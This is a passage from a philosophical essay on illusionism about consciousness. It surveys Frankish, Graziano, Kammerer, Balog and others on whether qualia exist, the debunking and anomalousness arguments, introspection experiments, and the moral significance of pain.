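Illusionists can also accept ordinary talk about how things feel. In Frankish's example, Lucy sees *King Lear* and remarks that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no anguish on the stage, and the actor's words and gestures were not themselves heart-breaking, but her remark makes sense because she is talking about a fictional agony. Frankish thinks that people who describe the feel of an experience are also describing a fiction, though most of them don't know it. Psychologists can use such descriptions as clues to what the brain is doing without assuming they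 are true.

The model does not make the experience conscious. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish has checked, explains that on this view many animals have conscious experiences but little or no ability to introspect. They would go through the earlier stages without forming any idea of a private inner world. The summary adds that information from introspection becomes attached to the perception of the apple, so the striking quality seems to be on the apple's surface. This fits Harman's observation that Eloise finds only features of the tree when she tries to attend to her experience.

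### Four accounts of what people misperceive in themselves

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars joined in a way that no solid object could be. Richard Gregory designed an ungainly solid object that looks like a Penrose triangle from only one angle. Humphrey thinks that a brain state can likewise look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seem to have impossible, magical properties to the person who introspects it. He proposes that such states arise when evaluative responses to a stimulus no longer lead to outward behaviour but interact with incoming signals in feedback loops.

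Humphrey also thinks that natural selection favoured this "magic show" because it gives creatures a new interest in their own existence and makes them engage more deeply with their surroundings. If he is right, the illusion has a function, whereas a pure feel has no obvious one. But these benefits are conjectural, and creatures might have come to value their lives without any illusion. Humphrey now prefers to call his view "phenomenal surrealism". In *Redder than Red*, he argues that sensations express how stimulation really affects a person and so should not count as illusory. Gorbachev, a philosopher who has written with Frankish, replied in 2026 that this is illusionism in the language of realism.

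The American philosopher Derk Pereboom compares introspection to colour vision. Vision may represent apples as having a quality that resembles people's sensations but that apples lack. Introspection may likewise represent experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. Pereboom calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis and defends it only as an open possibility. He suggests that errors about colour are easier to accept because people can check what they see with instruments or from another position, whereas nobody can check introspection this way. His hypothesis does not specify a mechanism, so it is compatible with Humphrey's feedback loops and other proposals.

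In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Graziano (2024) begins with Bob, who looks at an apple and says that it is red. Neuroscientists can trace his words from his speech muscles, through networks for language and thought, to a model of the apple in his visual system. Bob then says that he also has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that Bob could not say this unless his brain contained information that represents him as having an experience. The question is what real thing, if any, this information is about.

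Graziano looks for something that can affect nerve cells, roughly resembles what people describe, and changes when their reports change. He thinks attention fits. Attention is a process in which signals in the brain compete and some become stronger, which gives them more influence on what the person does. If Bob says he wasn't conscious of a road sign, he almost certainly wasn't attending to it. Experimenters can separate attention from reported experience, but only with difficulty.

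In Graziano's theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. He compares this schema to the brain's model of the body. A man with his eyes shut can say that his arm is raised, but he can't describe its muscles and blood vessels, and if he lost the arm he might still seem to feel it. The attention schema likewise omits the nerve cells and the competition among them, and represents attention as a mind that vividly takes hold of something.

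Graziano thinks "caricature" is a better word than "illusion", because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real. He doubts what he calls hard illusionism, the view that the model represents nothing at all, because evolution is unlikely to have given almost everyone a useless model. Frankish also thinks the model tracks something real, so this objection doesn't apply to him. In his summary, Frankish calls his version of the model a "reactivity schema" because it tracks the whole pattern of a person's reactions.

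There is more evidence that attention is linked to what people report, but attention doesn't easily explain why green and red seem to feel different, since people can attend equally to both. Reactions can differ between colours, but people can also distinguish two similar shades of green that they react to in almost the same way. Frankish's theory therefore probably needs introspection to draw on the sensory state as well as the reactions to it, which his 2016 paper allows.

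### Where the distortion arises

Illusionists agree that people misrepresent their experiences but disagree about how. Gorbachev and Frankish (2025), in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, describe eight possible patterns by combining three distinctions:

- A distortion may add something that isn't there, or it may only simplify or leave out what is.
- It may lie in the concepts people apply to their experiences, or in something that comes before concepts.
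- People may or may not be able to get rid of it.

Gorbachev and Frankish do not choose between the patterns, and call for experiments. The distinction between adding and leaving out resembles the one between "rich" and "sparse" illusions in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*. In a rich illusion, introspection represents the experience of the apple incorrectly, for example as having a simple quality. In a sparse illusion, it represents the experience incompletely, and the person draws a false conclusion. David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that people sometimes go from not perceiving that something has a feature to perceiving that it lacks the feature. In this way, someone who notices no complexity in an experience might conclude that it is simple.

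Shabasson also attributes the illusion to inference. On this theory, people have no access to how their brains classify their sensory states, and they tend to regard the resulting judgements as infallible. Dennett gives thinking an even larger role. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he calls the conviction that there must be qualia "a theorist's illusion" and credits Richard Power with finding its source. According to Power, people know that a picture has paint as well as a subject, so when they learn that perception involves mental representations, they expect these to have a visible medium too.

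If the illusion comes from bad theory, people who give up the theory should be able to lose the illusion, and people who have never thought about representation might not have it. Frankish expects the illusion to persist, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does, though meditation or hypnosis might partly dispel it. Psychologists could investigate both predictions.

If introspection is accurate and people only describe its results badly, the felt quality they are trying to describe may still be real. Gorbachev, in *Consciousness and illusion*, therefore considers a distortion within introspection itself much more dangerous for believers in qualia, although he thinks they can still raise objections that illusionists have not answered.

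### A program with limited access to its own states

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small program that Buck Shlegeris wrote to try out some of these mechanisms. The user enters a colour as a number from 0 to 255, on a wheel where 255 is next to 0. The program stores each number, but the part that answers questions, a theorem prover called Z3, receives only the differences between the numbers.

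Suppose the user enters 20, 24 and 120. Z3 receives the differences 4, 96 and 100, and can work out that the first colour is more like the second than the third. If the user asks whether the first colour is 20, the program answers that it doesn't know. The number is in the program's memory, but Z3 has no access to it and no information about why it lacks access. Muehlhauser compares this to ineffability, since people can tell that red is more like orange than like blue but can't say what red itself is like. Chalmers had suggested a similar explanation in 1990, in which the brain has lost information about the original wavelengths by the time signals from the eye affect speech, so the speaker can report only that two things look different.

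Similar reasoning makes an inverted spectrum seem possible. If we added 50 to each number, the differences would stay the same, so knowing that another agent finds the same colours similar doesn't reveal that agent's numbers. In the notes to the code, which have the same title, Shlegeris reports that when the user asks whether any two agents see colours the same, the program replies that this statement and its negation are both possible.

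The program also accepts that an agent can have an illusion of red but rules out an illusion of having an experience of red. This answer comes from a theory by the French philosopher François Kammerer, who thinks that people are born with assumptions about the mind from which the following argument can be built:

1. To have an illusion of something is to be affected mentally as if one were experiencing it accurately, although it is absent.
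2. So to have an illusion of an experience would be to be affected as if one were experiencing that experience accurately, although one did not have it.
3. But anyone who is affected in that way does have the experience.
4. So the person would both have the experience and not have it, which is impossible.

If Kammerer is right, people will find illusionism absurd even if it is true, because their built-in idea of an illusion rules it out. Illusionists avoid the contradiction by rejecting the third step. They say a person can represent having an experience with a certain feel, and react accordingly, without having such an experience.

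How the program stores and shares information can explain its answers without supposing that it has qualia. This doesn't show that people give such answers for the same reason. Its programmer also supplied the assumptions behind its answer about illusions, so the program didn't reach them by examining its own states. The program's claims about its colours are also true, because the colours do have values that Z3 can't access. It therefore illustrates limited knowledge of a real property better than belief in an unreal one, and a physicalist who believes in qualia could accept everything it shows. Muehlhauser concedes that the program would illustrate illusionism better if it were clearly mistaken about its own infallibility.

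Muehlhauser and Shlegeris had hoped to add features of human consciousness one by one until researchers found it difficult to say what was missing. They decided not to continue. Much of the code only served the theorem prover, and ordinary logic couldn't easily express a belief that people hold by default but would give up after an argument. Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify it in perhaps a fifth of cases, but he later thought this was too optimistic.

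### The debunking argument

If illusionists can explain the belief in qualia, they can use the explanation as an argument against qualia. Frankish takes the argument from Chalmers, who sees its force but does not accept its conclusion:

1. If causes that have nothing to do with a thing fully explain why people believe in it, their belief is no evidence that it exists.
2. Processes in the brain fully explain why people believe in phenomenal properties, and phenomenal properties have nothing to do with those processes.
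3. So the belief is no evidence that there are phenomenal properties.
4. Without other evidence, it is reasonable to regard them as illusory.

The argument has the same form as a case against UFOs. If weather balloons and tricks of the light explained every sighting, the sightings would give us no reason to believe in alien spacecraft.

The argument is strongest against people who think that qualia are non-physical and have no effects, because they have to accept that even a zombie would insist that it had qualia. Graziano asks how a feeling, once the brain had produced it, could change the activity of nerve cells so that the person could report it. The eye has cells that turn light into signals, but nobody has found cells that turn feelings into signals. Bob's having a feeling isn't enough to explain why he believes he has one. His brain also has a pattern of blood flow, and he can't report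 that, because nothing turns it into information he can use.

Physicalists who believe in qualia can reject the second premise. If a felt quality is a brain state that helps to cause the belief that qualia exist, then the belief depends partly on the quality. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau argues that ordinary physicalism can naturally explain people's puzzlement about consciousness. An illusionist may answer that this is like discovering that supposed alien spacecraft were balloons and concluding that UFOs are real. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether a brain state can be what people mean by a felt quality, and Frankish and Balog disagree about that.

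Chalmers's "meta-problem" is to explain why people think there is a problem of consciousness. A solution would explain, without assuming that qualia exist, why people judge that they are conscious and that no physical theory can account for this. The illusion problem is the version of the meta-problem for people who think these judgements are false. Chalmers believes in qualia but thinks everyone should want a solution. In remarks from 2017 that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the existing illusionist accounts "very sketchy".

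Chalmers avoids the debunking argument by denying that a belief about experience gets its justification from its causes. He holds that people are acquainted with their phenomenal properties, meaning they are aware of them directly and not through any causal process. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) quotes his claim that anyone who has an experience automatically stands in an "intimate epistemic relation" to it. In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, Maung (2023) likewise defends the view that acquaintance can justify a belief about experience even if the experience did not cause the belief. Mathematics offers some support for separating justification from causes, since people can be justified in believing that seven is prime even if seven has no effects.

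This reply is consistent, and it shows that the first premise is not obvious. But someone who doubts that seven is prime can check the proof, and there is no comparable check on acquaintance. Frankish adds that people can think, speak and remember only through representations in the brain, which could be mistaken. Any certainty that acquaintance provides would not influence these representations, so readers of a book defending acquaintance would learn nothing from it about whether its author was acquainted with anything.

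### The argument from anomalousness

Frankish has another argument that also applies to people who think qualia are physical:

1. If something resists physical explanation, or people can detect it from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion, provided that a mistake is possible.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and only the person who has them can detect them.
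3. A mistake about them is possible, because people are aware of them only through mental representations, and nobody can check these by introspection.
4. So the best explanation is that phenomenal properties are illusory.

To support the third premise, he imagines a creature that has phenomenal properties but doesn't mentally represent them. It couldn't believe it had them, remember them or act on them, so they would mean nothing to it. People who have beliefs about their own phenomenal properties must therefore represent them, and representations can be wrong.

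The argument turns the usual evidence for dualism into evidence for illusionism. But it is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on how good the rival explanations are. For example, if Balog's account of phenomenal concepts explains the gap between feels and brain states, the gap is no sign that feels are unreal. Physicists have also encountered real phenomena that their theories could not explain, as Maxwell did with electromagnetism. Frankish can answer that anyone with the right instruments could detect those phenomena.

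Illusionists also have to explain how the illusion of qualia arises. The neuroscientists Marinsek and Gazzaniga, whom Muehlhauser quotes, observe that it is much easier to call a magic trick an illusion than to say how the magician did it. They suspect there may be many separate illusions, each with its own mechanism in the brain. The proposals by Graziano, Humphrey and Frankish make the illusionist's explanation more credible, but none yet explains in detail why particular experiences seem to feel as they do.

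### Representing a quality that nothing has

William Robinson asked how a mind could come to represent phenomenal greenness if nothing had ever had it. The question is hardest for people who think a representation gets its content from causal contact with what it represents. On that view, people can think about water because water has affected them or the people they learned the word from. But if nothing has ever been phenomenally green, phenomenal greenness has never affected anyone. People also can't assemble the idea from familiar parts, the way they can with the idea of a twenty-metre human, because phenomenal greenness is a simple quality.

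One answer Frankish considers is that the representation has its content because phenomenal greenness *would* cause it if there were any. He doesn't find this attractive, and it is unclear what determines the effects a quality would have if nothing has ever had it. He prefers the view that a representation's content depends on its role in the mind, including its links to other concepts, sensory states and behaviour. A representation can have such a role even if what it represents doesn't exist, so this view makes it easier to understand how people can think about ghosts or phenomenal qualities.

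He also suggests that the idea of phenomenal greenness has two parts:

- A general idea of a simple, intrinsic property of experience that people know immediately. It might be innate, or people might work it out for themselves or learn it from their culture.
- An ability to recognise a certain type of sensory state when it occurs, which lets a person think of it as "this kind".

Together these give the idea of "*this kind* of simple, intrinsic property". The ability to recognise the state is real, but the state is a complicated physical one, so the idea as a whole applies to nothing. Frankish compares it to a trusting guest at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm". Something is in front of the guest, perhaps a piece of cloth, but it is not ectoplasm of any kind.

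This answers the point about simplicity, because the idea of a simple quality need not be simple. It also explains how the ideas of phenomenal greenness and phenomenal redness could differ, since people would recognise a different sensory state for each. A believer in qualia can reply that this account makes phenomenal greenness something people know only by description, whereas they seem to know exactly which quality it is. Levine thinks that thoughts about experience are too rich and specific to explain without real phenomenal properties. Much like Balog, he suggests that when people think about how an experience feels, the feel itself is part of the thought.

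Frankish doubts that putting a feel into a thought would explain how the thought represents the feel, since putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. The philosopher Georges Rey argues that some mechanism would have to detect the feel and pass information about it to the rest of the mind. That mechanism would need its own representations, and illusionists could then appeal to the same kind of representation without the feel. Balog can reply that the feel determines what the thought is about because of how the mind uses the feel. But then the use partly determines what the thought is about, and the illusionist will ask whether the use could be enough without the feel.

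## Whether we could be wrong that we have qualia

Illusionists think qualia, in the broad sense of phenomenal character, seem to exist but don't, much like Macbeth's imagined dagger. Their critics answer that pain is different from the dagger, because if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are. If the critics are right, there is no illusion to explain.

### Seeming to be in pain

René Descartes gave the classic version of this thought in his *Meditations* of 1641. He supposed that he might be dreaming, with no light, noise or fire near him. It still seemed to him that he saw light, heard a noise and felt warm, and he held that this could not be false. Illusionists can accept this claim, but they disagree with their critics about what the seeming consists in.

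Balog offers an explanation of Descartes's certainty. When she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, that thought is part of her awareness of it, so she can't really be thinking about maple syrup instead. She holds that the same is true of feelings. When someone attends to their anger, the anger is part of their awareness of it, so it can't be missing.

Saul Kripke's comparison of pain with heat, which Levine took up, supports a similar view. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke said that God could create heat just by setting molecules moving, but would have to do something more to make creatures feel it as heat. Pain requires no such further step, he argued, because a state that feels like pain is already pain. Kripke was arguing against the identity theory, but his claim also conflicts with illusionism.

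The American philosopher John Searle used the point against Dennett. He invited readers to pinch themselves, and argued that nobody can show that the resulting feeling is merely an appearance of something else. In a passage that Frankish quotes, Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". The British philosopher Galen Strawson has called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. Shabasson quotes him as saying that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain".

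As an argument against illusionism, the objection runs as follows:

1. Illusionists accept that it seems to S that S is having an experience with a painful feel.
2. This can seem so to S only if S is having an experience with a painful feel.
3. So S is having an experience with a painful feel.
4. So at least one experience has phenomenal character, and illusionism is false.

Illusionists reject the second step. That step is plausible only if seeming is itself phenomenal, meaning that how things seem to S is a matter of what it is like to be S at the time.

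### What "seems" means

Frankish thinks the objection depends on an ambiguity. "It seems to S that S is having a greenish experience" could mean that S is having an introspective experience with a greenish feel. The second step is then trivially true, but illusionists deny that anyone has introspective experiences with such a feel. The sentence could also mean that S introspectively represents an experience as greenish. A representation can be false, so the greenish feel need not exist.

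The critic may insist that this representation would need a greenish feel of its own to convince anyone. Frankish denies this, because he thinks a representation's content depends on its causes or its role in the mind. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) discusses a different reply from Pereboom. Pereboom allows that the representation also seems to have a feel, but calls this a second illusion. The series of illusions soon stops, since people don't go on introspecting their introspections. Frankish thinks this position is coherent but wonders why the representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience.

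Another version of the objection appeals to more cautious claims. Someone who begins to doubt that there is a green patch on the wall can still claim that there seems to be one. They can't retreat further and say that there only seems to seem to be one, so the claim about how things seem is apparently certain. Frankish agrees that we have no ordinary way of correcting a sincere and attentive report of how things seem. But he borrows Dennett's suggestion that this authority may resemble an author's. Nobody can correct Shakespeare about whether there was blood on Macbeth's dagger, because Shakespeare invented the scene rather than observed it.

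Each side can accuse the other of begging the question. Illusionists deny the critics' second step, so the critics can't use it to refute them. But when illusionists define seeming as representing, they assume that seeming involves nothing more, and the critics think it does. The charge against the critics is stronger here, because Searle and Strawson are trying to show that illusionism is impossible. To block their argument, an illusionist needs only a coherent sense of "seems" in which experiences could seem to have feels without having them, and Frankish supplies one. His definition doesn't settle whether things seem to us only in that sense.

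Balog argues that illusionism fails when people apply it to themselves. The illusionist has to say, "I am aware of what appears to be q, but q doesn't exist", where q is some experience. Balog holds that the speaker can form the idea of "what appears to be q" only by being aware of q. She accepts that the same claim doesn't look absurd when stated in terms of brain functions. But neither does "Water is not H₂O" to someone who knows no chemistry, even though it denies that water is water. Her theory that thoughts about feelings contain the feelings gives the critics a reason for the second step. But she supports that theory by appealing to what anyone can notice in introspection, and illusionists think introspection is misleading on this point.

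Tartaglia, who accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism, raises a different objection. When he closes his eyes, he is inclined to judge that there is a vivid red patch. According to physicalist illusionists, nothing like a red patch exists in his brain or anywhere else. If they are right, his inclination has a cause, but he has no evidence for what he is inclined to believe, and he might as well be blurting out words that he can't hold back. In ordinary illusions, people do have evidence, even though it is misleading. A stick in water looks bent, and this look is a reason to think that it is bent.

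Illusionists can answer that an introspective representation has the same role as the look, since it comes before the judgement and responds to a real state of the brain. The judgement then has a basis, but the person could not recognise that basis as a reason independently of finding it convincing. Tartaglia is right that evidence in this sense is less than most people think they have.

He also argues that illusionism undermines science. Scientists built their picture of the physical world from experience, and if our judgements about experience are completely unreliable, that picture is in doubt. He compares this to finding that a book Egyptologists had relied on for a thousand years was worthless. Frankish replies that we can be right that we are looking at a red postbox even if we are wrong that seeing it has a reddish feel. This is a good reply, because scientists can rely on their eyes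 to read an instrument without knowing what reading it feels like.

### Mistakes about experience

Psychologists have found that people make mistakes when they describe what they see. In 1976, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied one such case, which philosophers call colour phi. They briefly lit a coloured spot and then a spot of another colour a short distance away. In the version that Dennett made famous, each spot stayed on for 150 milliseconds, with a 50-millisecond gap between them. Observers reported seeing a single spot move across and abruptly change colour about halfway.

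Nothing moved, and the brain had no information about the second colour until the second spot came on. There are at least two ways to explain the reports. The brain may delay the experience until it has registered both spots, and then produce an experience of a moving spot that changes colour. Or the observers may first experience two separate spots, and the brain may then replace their memory of them with a memory of movement. On the first explanation, the observers are wrong about the spots but right about their experience. They are wrong about an experience only on the second explanation, and that experience is already over. Dennett thinks nothing could decide between the two explanations. If he is right, colour phi is weak evidence that we make mistakes about experience.

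Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson published a more direct test in 2020. They tracked people's eyes while virtual-reality headsets showed them real places all around them. At some point the computer removed the colour from everything except the area each person was looking at, and the coloured area moved with their gaze. When less than 5% of the display was in colour, almost a third of the observers failed to notice. In a second experiment, people deliberately attended to the edges of the scene and still missed the loss of colour over a large part of what they could see.

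This experiment casts doubt on people's normal impression that they see colour everywhere at once. The observers' experience of the surroundings may have turned grey without their noticing, or it may never have been as colourful as they supposed. In either case, they misjudged what their experience was like. Alternatively, the brain may have filled in the missing colour, so that their experience was still colourful and they were wrong only about the display. They would then have been right about their experience, but this explanation needs evidence that the brain fills in colour over so large an area.

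Dennett uses similar failures to challenge believers in qualia, as Frankish reports. Two pictures alternate with a brief blank between them, and one object changes colour each time. Many people take a long time to notice the change. Dennett asks believers in qualia whether their qualia were changing before they noticed. If they say yes, their qualia can change without their knowing. If they say no, their qualia seem to depend on what they judge. If they say they don't know, it is unclear what could settle the matter. A physicalist can accept the first answer, since a brain state can change without the person noticing, but someone who thinks we know our qualia infallibly can't.

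These people were wrong, if at all, about which colours their experience involved or how far the colour extended, not about whether they were having an experience. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, illustrates the difference with a story about a student joining a fraternity. The members blindfold him and warn him that they are going to cut his neck with a razor, then touch his skin with an icicle. At first he thinks it hurts, but a moment later he realises that he only feels cold. We can easily believe that he mistook a feeling of cold for pain, but it is much harder to believe that he had no feeling at all while everything appeared to him exactly as if he were in pain.

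The experiments therefore support the view that people can be wrong about what their experience is like, but they support illusionism only indirectly. They make it harder to claim that introspection can never err, and Frankish's argument from anomalousness requires only that error be possible. Balog accepts that people may misjudge their peripheral vision but denies that this casts doubt on experiences they are attending to. Her restriction is reasonable, though the second headset experiment gives some reason to question it. It is hard to see how any experiment could show that someone who seemed to have a felt quality had none, because psychologists have to rely on people's reports, and believers in qualia and illusionists expect the same reports.

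### Why this illusion seems impossible

People who measure the Müller-Lyer lines readily accept that the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. Almost nobody accepts as readily that consciousness is an illusion. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer points out that philosophers who reject illusionism often call it insane or absurd, not merely false. As an illusionist, he thinks a theory of the illusion must also explain this reaction, a problem he calls the illusion meta-problem.

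Being very sure that we have experiences doesn't set this belief apart from others. Kammerer is also very sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is only hallucinating them. He can't form a clear idea of what it would be to seem to have an experience of red without having one. He thinks Pereboom's comparison with colour doesn't account for this difference, since people easily understand the claim that tomatoes only look red.

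Kammerer's earlier explanation appealed to built-in assumptions about what an illusion is. The newer one, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, derives the same result from a more basic assumption about resemblance. People are born, he suggests, with an unconscious theory of the mind, which he sums up in four principles:

- Things can appear to a person, either correctly or incorrectly.
- They appear because the person is in an inner state, an experience, which happens to the person and is not something the person does.
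- For a thing to appear, the person must be in the state that resembles it most, out of all the states the person could be in.
- An experience of a thing is the state that makes that thing appear.

Suppose a red rose appears to Julie. By these principles, she is in the state that most resembles a red rose. She could be in that state with no rose in front of her, which explains how she could hallucinate one. Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. She must then be in the state that most resembles that experience. But nothing resembles an experience of a red rose as closely as the experience itself, so she must be having one. It follows that no one can seem to have an experience they aren't having. By the same reasoning, if Julie has the experience, it must appear to her that she has it.

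Kammerer thinks that experiences resemble roses according to our built-in theory, not that they really do. Untrained people similarly tend to believe that a thrown ball keeps moving because of a force stored inside it. To state illusionism without contradiction, he replaces the built-in idea of appearing with his own. On his definition, something appears to a person when the person is momentarily disposed to believe in it and other beliefs can't remove that disposition. In this sense, experiences can appear to have phenomenal character without having it.

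Kammerer's theory shows how illusionism could seem absurd and still be true, but he doesn't claim to have evidence that people hold the unconscious theory he attributes to them. Believers in qualia have a much simpler explanation, which is that illusionism seems impossible because it is. If psychologists found independent evidence for Kammerer's principles, the apparent absurdity of illusionism would count for much less. Without such evidence, his theory removes an objection only for people who already have other reasons to be illusionists.

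Some evidence suggests that the resistance isn't universal. The philosopher Jay Garfield finds similar views in the work of Vasubandhu, an ancient Buddhist thinker, and Frankish suspects that the hostility of Western philosophers partly reflects their culture. Pete Mandik observes that few people outside philosophy departments find anything inexplicable in their experience when they introspect. Kammerer can answer that Vasubandhu reached his view by long reflection, as physicists did when they gave up the idea of a stored force. But if the resistance turned out to depend heavily on education, an inborn theory would explain it poorly.

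### A chamber that swaps pain and pleasure

Shabasson argues that the belief in qualia is incoherent. Most people who believe in qualia think that someone in pain both has a felt state and is aware of what it is like. Shabasson argues that this view faces problems whether or not that awareness could ever be mistaken.

Suppose a person's awareness of their own felt state could be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber in which a machine controls a person's brain for ten minutes. On one setting, the person is in excruciating pain but is aware of it as intense pleasure, and afterwards remembers it as pleasure. On the other, the person is in a state of intense pleasure but is aware of it as excruciating pain. Shabasson expects everyone to choose the first setting. If so, people care only about how they are aware of the state, and the felt state itself is superfluous. But believers in qualia can't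 drop the felt state and keep the awareness, because the person would then have nothing to be aware of.

If instead the awareness could never be mistaken, anyone in a felt state would know that it was a felt state. Shabasson takes this knowledge to be part of what a felt state is, so a felt state has to be defined as a state that has certain other features and that the person knows to be a felt state. He compares this with defining a cow as whatever Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To find out whether Charles knows that Wendy is a cow, we would first have to find out whether she is one, but under the definition that depends on whether Charles knows that she is. Shabasson concludes that nothing could meet the conditions for being a felt state.

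Believers in qualia might claim that qualia can exist without our being aware of them. Shabasson replies by imagining two anaesthetics for a knee operation. One prevents pain, and the other allows the pain but prevents the patient from being aware of it in any way. Patients would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Martine Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher who believes in phenomenal consciousness, had already suggested an answer in 2016. Frankish quotes her as saying that having a phenomenal property and being aware of having it are "one and the same thing". If so, there would be no separate awareness for the machine to tamper with. Shabasson thinks that knowing something always differs from what is known, as knowing that snow is white differs from snow's being white. This is clearly true of snow, but Nida-Rümelin claims that experience is an exception. She still has to explain how it could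 be, and Levine, who takes qualia seriously, admits that he has no coherent account of it.

The charge of circularity is easier to answer. The angles of every flat triangle necessarily add up to 180 degrees, but we can define a triangle by its three straight sides and prove this afterwards. Likewise, the nature of a felt state could guarantee that anyone in it knows they are, even if its definition doesn't mention that knowledge. Shabasson objects that if the definition left out the knowledge, someone could be in a felt state and not know it. This doesn't follow if the features that are in the definition guarantee the knowledge.

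The chamber is a more serious problem, especially for people who think felt states are distinct from awareness of them. A physicalist might allow small mistakes, such as those about colour at the edge of vision, but deny that anyone could be in agony and be aware of it only as delight. The physicalist would then need to explain why there is a limit to how wrong we can be. One answer is that a state counts as agony partly because of how the person reacts to it, but this makes how agony feels depend on those reactions, which is close to what illusionists say about pain.

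### Why pain matters if nothing feels bad

Many people who find these arguments inconclusive reject illusionism on moral grounds. Strawson writes that if it is true, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain". Frankish answers that illusionists reject a theory about pain but accept that people are in pain. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Frankish says that if someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state he dislikes very much, which he calls pain whatever its nature turns out to be.

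Strawson can reply that this keeps the word but leaves out what made pain bad. Kammerer, though an illusionist, has tried to show how strong this worry is. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. In the morning he remembers nothing, and the episodes have no lasting effect on him. His suffering still seems terrible, apparently because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines a zombie twin who goes through the same physical and functional states without any felt quality. If felt pain is bad in itself, the twin's state could be exactly as bad as Piotr's only by an amazing coincidence. Illusionists think all real suffering is like the twin's, so they may have to revise their view of how bad it is.

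Frankish thinks the comparison is unfair because people imagine the two cases differently. When Frankish imagines Piotr, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had himself and supposes that Piotr's is worse, but for the twin he has only a vague list of desires and judgements to go on. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembered was itself a functional state, so imagining the twin completely would mean imagining the same suffering as Piotr's. This shows that an illusionist can consistently think suffering is no less bad than other people think it is, although it won't persuade anyone who thinks the remembered pain had a real feel.

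Frankish's other reply doesn't assume illusionism. To judge how bad the feel is by itself, we have to imagine removing everything else that pain involves. Piotr must not be tense or afraid, his heart must not race, the pain must not hold his attention, and he must not want it to stop or even believe that he is in pain. Frankish can't imagine that what remains would be excruciating. This is persuasive against people who think the feel could exist without any of the reactions. It is less persuasive against physicalists such as Balog, who can say that the feel and some of these reactions are aspects of one brain state.

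Frankish thinks pain is bad because of what it does to us. It takes over our attention, disrupts our thinking, and makes us anxious, helpless, and desperate for relief. A critic will ask why any of this matters if it doesn't feel like anything. Frankish can reply that people already care about some of these effects for their own sake, since nobody wants to be helpless or desperate. But he can't give the answer many people find most natural, that they know pain is bad just by feeling it.

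Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, doubts that sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states, gives a being a special moral status. His target is the view that a sentient being matters much more than an otherwise very similar being that isn't sentient. One of his arguments concerns borderline cases:

1. If physicalism is true and introspection misrepresents our experiences, the word "phenomenal" refers to whichever brain processes our introspective judgements respond to.
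2. Those processes have many properties at once. They might, for example, send information to many parts of the brain, take place in the cortex and be available to a system for language.
3. Many animals and artificial systems may have processes with some of these properties and not others. Often nothing will settle whether their states are phenomenal.
4. A property with such great moral importance should be definitely present or definitely absent in most cases.
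5. So being phenomenal probably doesn't have this importance.

Kammerer's other argument is that people's belief that felt states are especially valuable rests on how they appear in introspection, and loses its support if introspection misrepresents them. He thinks both arguments still work if we replace phenomenal properties with the quasi-phenomenal properties that illusionists accept.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that our concept of consciousness may include enough truths about what consciousness does to pick out a single property, which would make borderline cases rare. Dung also defends the weaker claim that phenomenal consciousness sometimes contributes to a being's value. Kammerer answers that this weaker claim does not affect his conclusion. He compares consciousness to being a man, which contributes to having rights because men are human, but gives men no rights that women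 lack.

The fourth step of Kammerer's argument is open to doubt, because adulthood matters a great deal morally even though it begins at no precise moment. He can reply that most people are clearly adults or clearly children, whereas the unclear cases of sentience might include whole species. Frankish's account of pain avoids much of the difficulty, because the reactions that make pain bad can vary in degree between creatures, and nobody has to decide exactly where phenomenal states begin.

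Balog raises a more practical objection, that illusionism will probably harm people's moral outlook if it spreads beyond universities. She also thinks it undermines illusionists' own moral concerns. According to Frankish, she fears that people will come to see themselves as intelligent but unfeeling robots. He replies that illusionists don't want people to stop talking about how experiences feel, any more than they want them to give up the icons on their laptops. He even expects illusionism to widen moral concern, because it removes the idea of a private inner world that nobody can check for in other creatures.

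Both philosophers are predicting how people would react, and arguments about the nature of pain can't show which of them is right. Even if Frankish is right that illusionism gives nobody a reason to care less about suffering, some people might still hear "pain has no felt quality" as "pain doesn't matter". That would be a good reason for illusionists to explain themselves carefully, but it would not be evidence that qualia exist.

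## How definitions change what is in dispute

Illusionists who say that pain has no felt quality do not mean that pain doesn't matter, though some people misread them that way. Philosophers also disagree about what illusionists are denying. Balog describes strong illusionism as the view that we are "not conscious at all", while Frankish says that illusionists accept consciousness and only give a different account of its nature.

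The sentence "consciousness does not exist" has several readings, and neither side accepts or rejects all of them.

| What the sentence might mean | Who accepts it | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever sees, hears or is in pain | Nobody in this debate | Everyone, including illusionists |
| Nobody can use what they perceive to reason, act or report | Nobody in this debate | Everyone, including illusionists |
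| Nothing has the four features on Dennett's list | Dennett, illusionists and many believers in milder qualia | Traditional believers in qualia |
| Experiences have no non-physical properties | Physicalists, whether or not they believe in qualia | Dualists |
| Experiences have no phenomenal character, physical or not | Illusionists | Phenomenal realists, including Balog and Chalmers |
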